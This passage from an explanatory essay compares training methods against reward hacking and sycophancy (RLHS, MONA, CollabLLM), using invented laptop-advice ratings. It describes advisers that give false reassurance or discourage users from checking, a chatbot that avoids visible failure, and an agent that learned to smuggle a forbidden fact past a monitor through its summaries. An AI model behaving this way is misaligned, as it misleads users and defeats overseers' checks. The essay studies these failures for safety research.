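A similar problem affects the true reply about the laptop. A user who buys the laptop before rating gives the false reassurance 1, whatever its tone, because the program won't start. The true reply keeps its earlier average of 4.0, since a user who bought nothing has no failure to observe. Participants in the human study who bought nothing also got no further information. The ranking is now right, but the true reply gets no credit for the money it saved the user. A false "no" about a suitable laptop would also go undetected unless the user checked. The chatbot that learned to talk simulated users out of booking a trip avoided visible failure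 in a similar way.

### Faults that appear later still

A later rating also has a cut-off. Suppose the adviser can give the laptop user three replies, with these invented ratings:

| Reply | On reading | After a week | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| This laptop will run the program (false) | 4.2 | 1 | 1 |
| It won't, but another at the same price will (until next year's version) | 4.1 | 5 | 2 |
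| It won't, and one that will last costs more | 3.7 | 4 | 5 |

A different reply wins in each column. Waiting a week punishes the lie and rewards the recommendation that will disappoint the user next year.

The adviser could also delay the discovery of a fault until after the rating, for example by telling the user to start with short clips, which a weak laptop can handle. This works on a real user with a real laptop, but it is less useful against a simulation that only reports whether the laptop meets the requirement.

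Liang and colleagues prove that, as the hindsight period grows, the rater's choices approach those of someone who has seen every consequence. The error in comparing two outcomes is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards at one step. So the share of the possible difference that the rater may miss is $\gamma^{N+1}$. With 50 steps of hindsight, that is about 0.5% if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but about 60% if $\gamma$ is 0.99. The guarantee is strong for people who care little about the distant future. For everyone else the hindsight period has to be very long, and the simulator has to be right about all of it.

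### Why MONA keeps outcomes out

Farquhar and colleagues describe *RLHS* as a treatment for sycophancy, which they class as single-step reward hacking. They say that hindsight feedback can bring back multi-step reward hacking.

The evidence comes from a new version of the loan experiment, in which an agent had to leave a forbidden fact out of its summaries. In the original, a monitor scored each summary and the agent then made the decision from it. In the new version, a frozen model made the decision from the summary, and the quality of that decision determined the summary's approval. Although training was still myopic, the agent learned to write summaries that conveyed the forbidden fact to the frozen model. Myopic training gave it no incentive to set up a hack for its own later self, but the approval rewarded it for setting one up for the frozen model to complete.

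The same thing could happen in the two-message laptop conversation. Suppose developers score the adviser's opening message by letting a frozen copy of the adviser finish the conversation and taking the user's final rating. If the copy always gives the false reassurance, asking which laptop it is leads to a 3.0, while discouraging the user from checking leads to a 4.2. Myopic training would then reward the discouraging message for the rating that comes after it.

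The loan result depends on a faulty outcome measure, because the researchers built the data so that using the forbidden fact would improve the score. In the marketplace, the outcome measure was sound but the customer's forecast was wrong. Each team tested its method on a fault that the method could address. A hindsight rater who saw only accurate loan decisions would approve of the summaries that produced them, and MONA would not prevent a single false claim that a television has 8K resolution.

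The disagreement is thus mostly about whether to trust the rater's forecast or the measured outcome. Farquhar and colleagues favour forecasts for future superhuman systems, and would leave single-step hacks to other methods such as scalable oversight, which helps people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Their position relies on methods that haven't yet been shown to work on such systems. The case for rating in hindsight looks stronger from the start for a shopping assistant whose claims a buyer can check in a minute.

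### Degrees of dependence on the outcome

Approval can depend on outcomes to a greater or lesser extent. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer sets approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects steps that only the agent could build on |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Misses good plans the overseer can't follow |
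| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score and not mention the hack behind it |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Lets the agent finish for real | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

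They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. *RLHS* is closest to the fourth, because a simulated user completes the task by deciding what to buy. The chatbot can nudge that user, but a nudge towards an unsuitable product lowers its reward if the simulated outcome reveals the fault.

Simulated hindsight has an advantage over real hindsight because the rater can judge an outcome before being affected by it. In his interview with Filan, David Lindner used the story of the pleasantly toxic chemical to explain this. He said that someone who saw a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving might well become suspicious, whereas someone who had already taken it would just approve. Filan answered that such suspicion might also lead an overseer to reject an odd business plan that the simulator correctly predicted would succeed.

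*RLHS* also assumes that the user's preferences $\theta$ stay fixed. That assumption is reasonable for someone who needs an 8K television, but it fails for Derek, the unhappy poet, because the person who gives the hindsight rating no longer wants what the original Derek wanted. MONA instead assumes that the overseer can tell, without seeing the result, that a sound step is better than the first step of a bad plan. This holds better for software tests than for advice.

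### Scoring a reply by the rest of the conversation

Some training methods look beyond the reply but stop before the user acts on it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, object that rewarding one reply at a time teaches models to answer immediately when they should ask what the user wants. They score a reply $m_j$ by

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R^*(\text{whole conversation} \mid g)\big]$$

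where $g$ is the user's goal. Another language model plays the user and continues the conversation for up to $w$ turns. The score $R^*$ has a task part, which compares the final document, program or answer with a reference, and an experience part, which penalises length and adds a language model's rating of engagement.

In one example, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately, with extra steps the user hadn't requested, and the other asked questions first. A language model rated the code more helpful. The questions scored far higher when the rating took the next two or three turns into account, because they led to a program that worked.

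Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way. On hard mathematics problems, the best trained version by this measure reached 16.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for the same model when it was only told to ask questions. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. But it also asked questions too often, and on a separate test it answered 72% of unambiguous questions directly, compared with 90% for the untrained model.

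By MONA's standard, this is a step back towards ordinary reinforcement learning, because a reply now gets credit for changing what the user says next. The number of turns $w$ works like the horizon in the Camera Dropbox game, where longer horizons made hacking more likely. If the conversation's score were just the laptop user's final rating, discouraging a check and then giving the false reply would score 4.2, while asking about the laptop and then telling the truth would score 4.0. Adding one point for a correct answer would raise the honest conversation to 5.0. This protection against rewarding the false reply depends on a reference answer, which is available for a mathematics problem but rarely for personal advice.

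### Using hindsight to train foresight

In his 2026 extension of MONA, Heath set out to map how safety changes as approval depends more on outcomes, but he left the simulated versions, the fourth and fifth in the list, for later work. He gives a good example of the dilemma with an AI system that designs scientific experiments. An overseer who rewards statistically significant results encourages the system to produce false discoveries, but one who rewards only adherence to a preregistered plan may keep it from discovering anything.

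Two papers from October 2026 use hindsight differently, to improve what a model does without it. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, a "teacher" reassesses an action after seeing its recorded consequence, and the agent learns to match the teacher's probabilities. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* has a model write down, before starting a task, what it may need to know or what may go wrong. A teacher with access to the finished attempt then corrects those forecasts. In both papers, the hindsight comes from recorded attempts at a task, not from a person's approval.

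Developers could likewise train a judge on many hindsight ratings and then have it score new replies before the outcomes are known. Such a judge might learn that users who get cheerful reassurance about a laptop tend to return it, which a user can't know from reading one reply. But it would also have the same problem as the prediction market, because a judge trained on the results of loan decisions could learn which summaries lead to high scores without learning that a forbidden fact was the reason.
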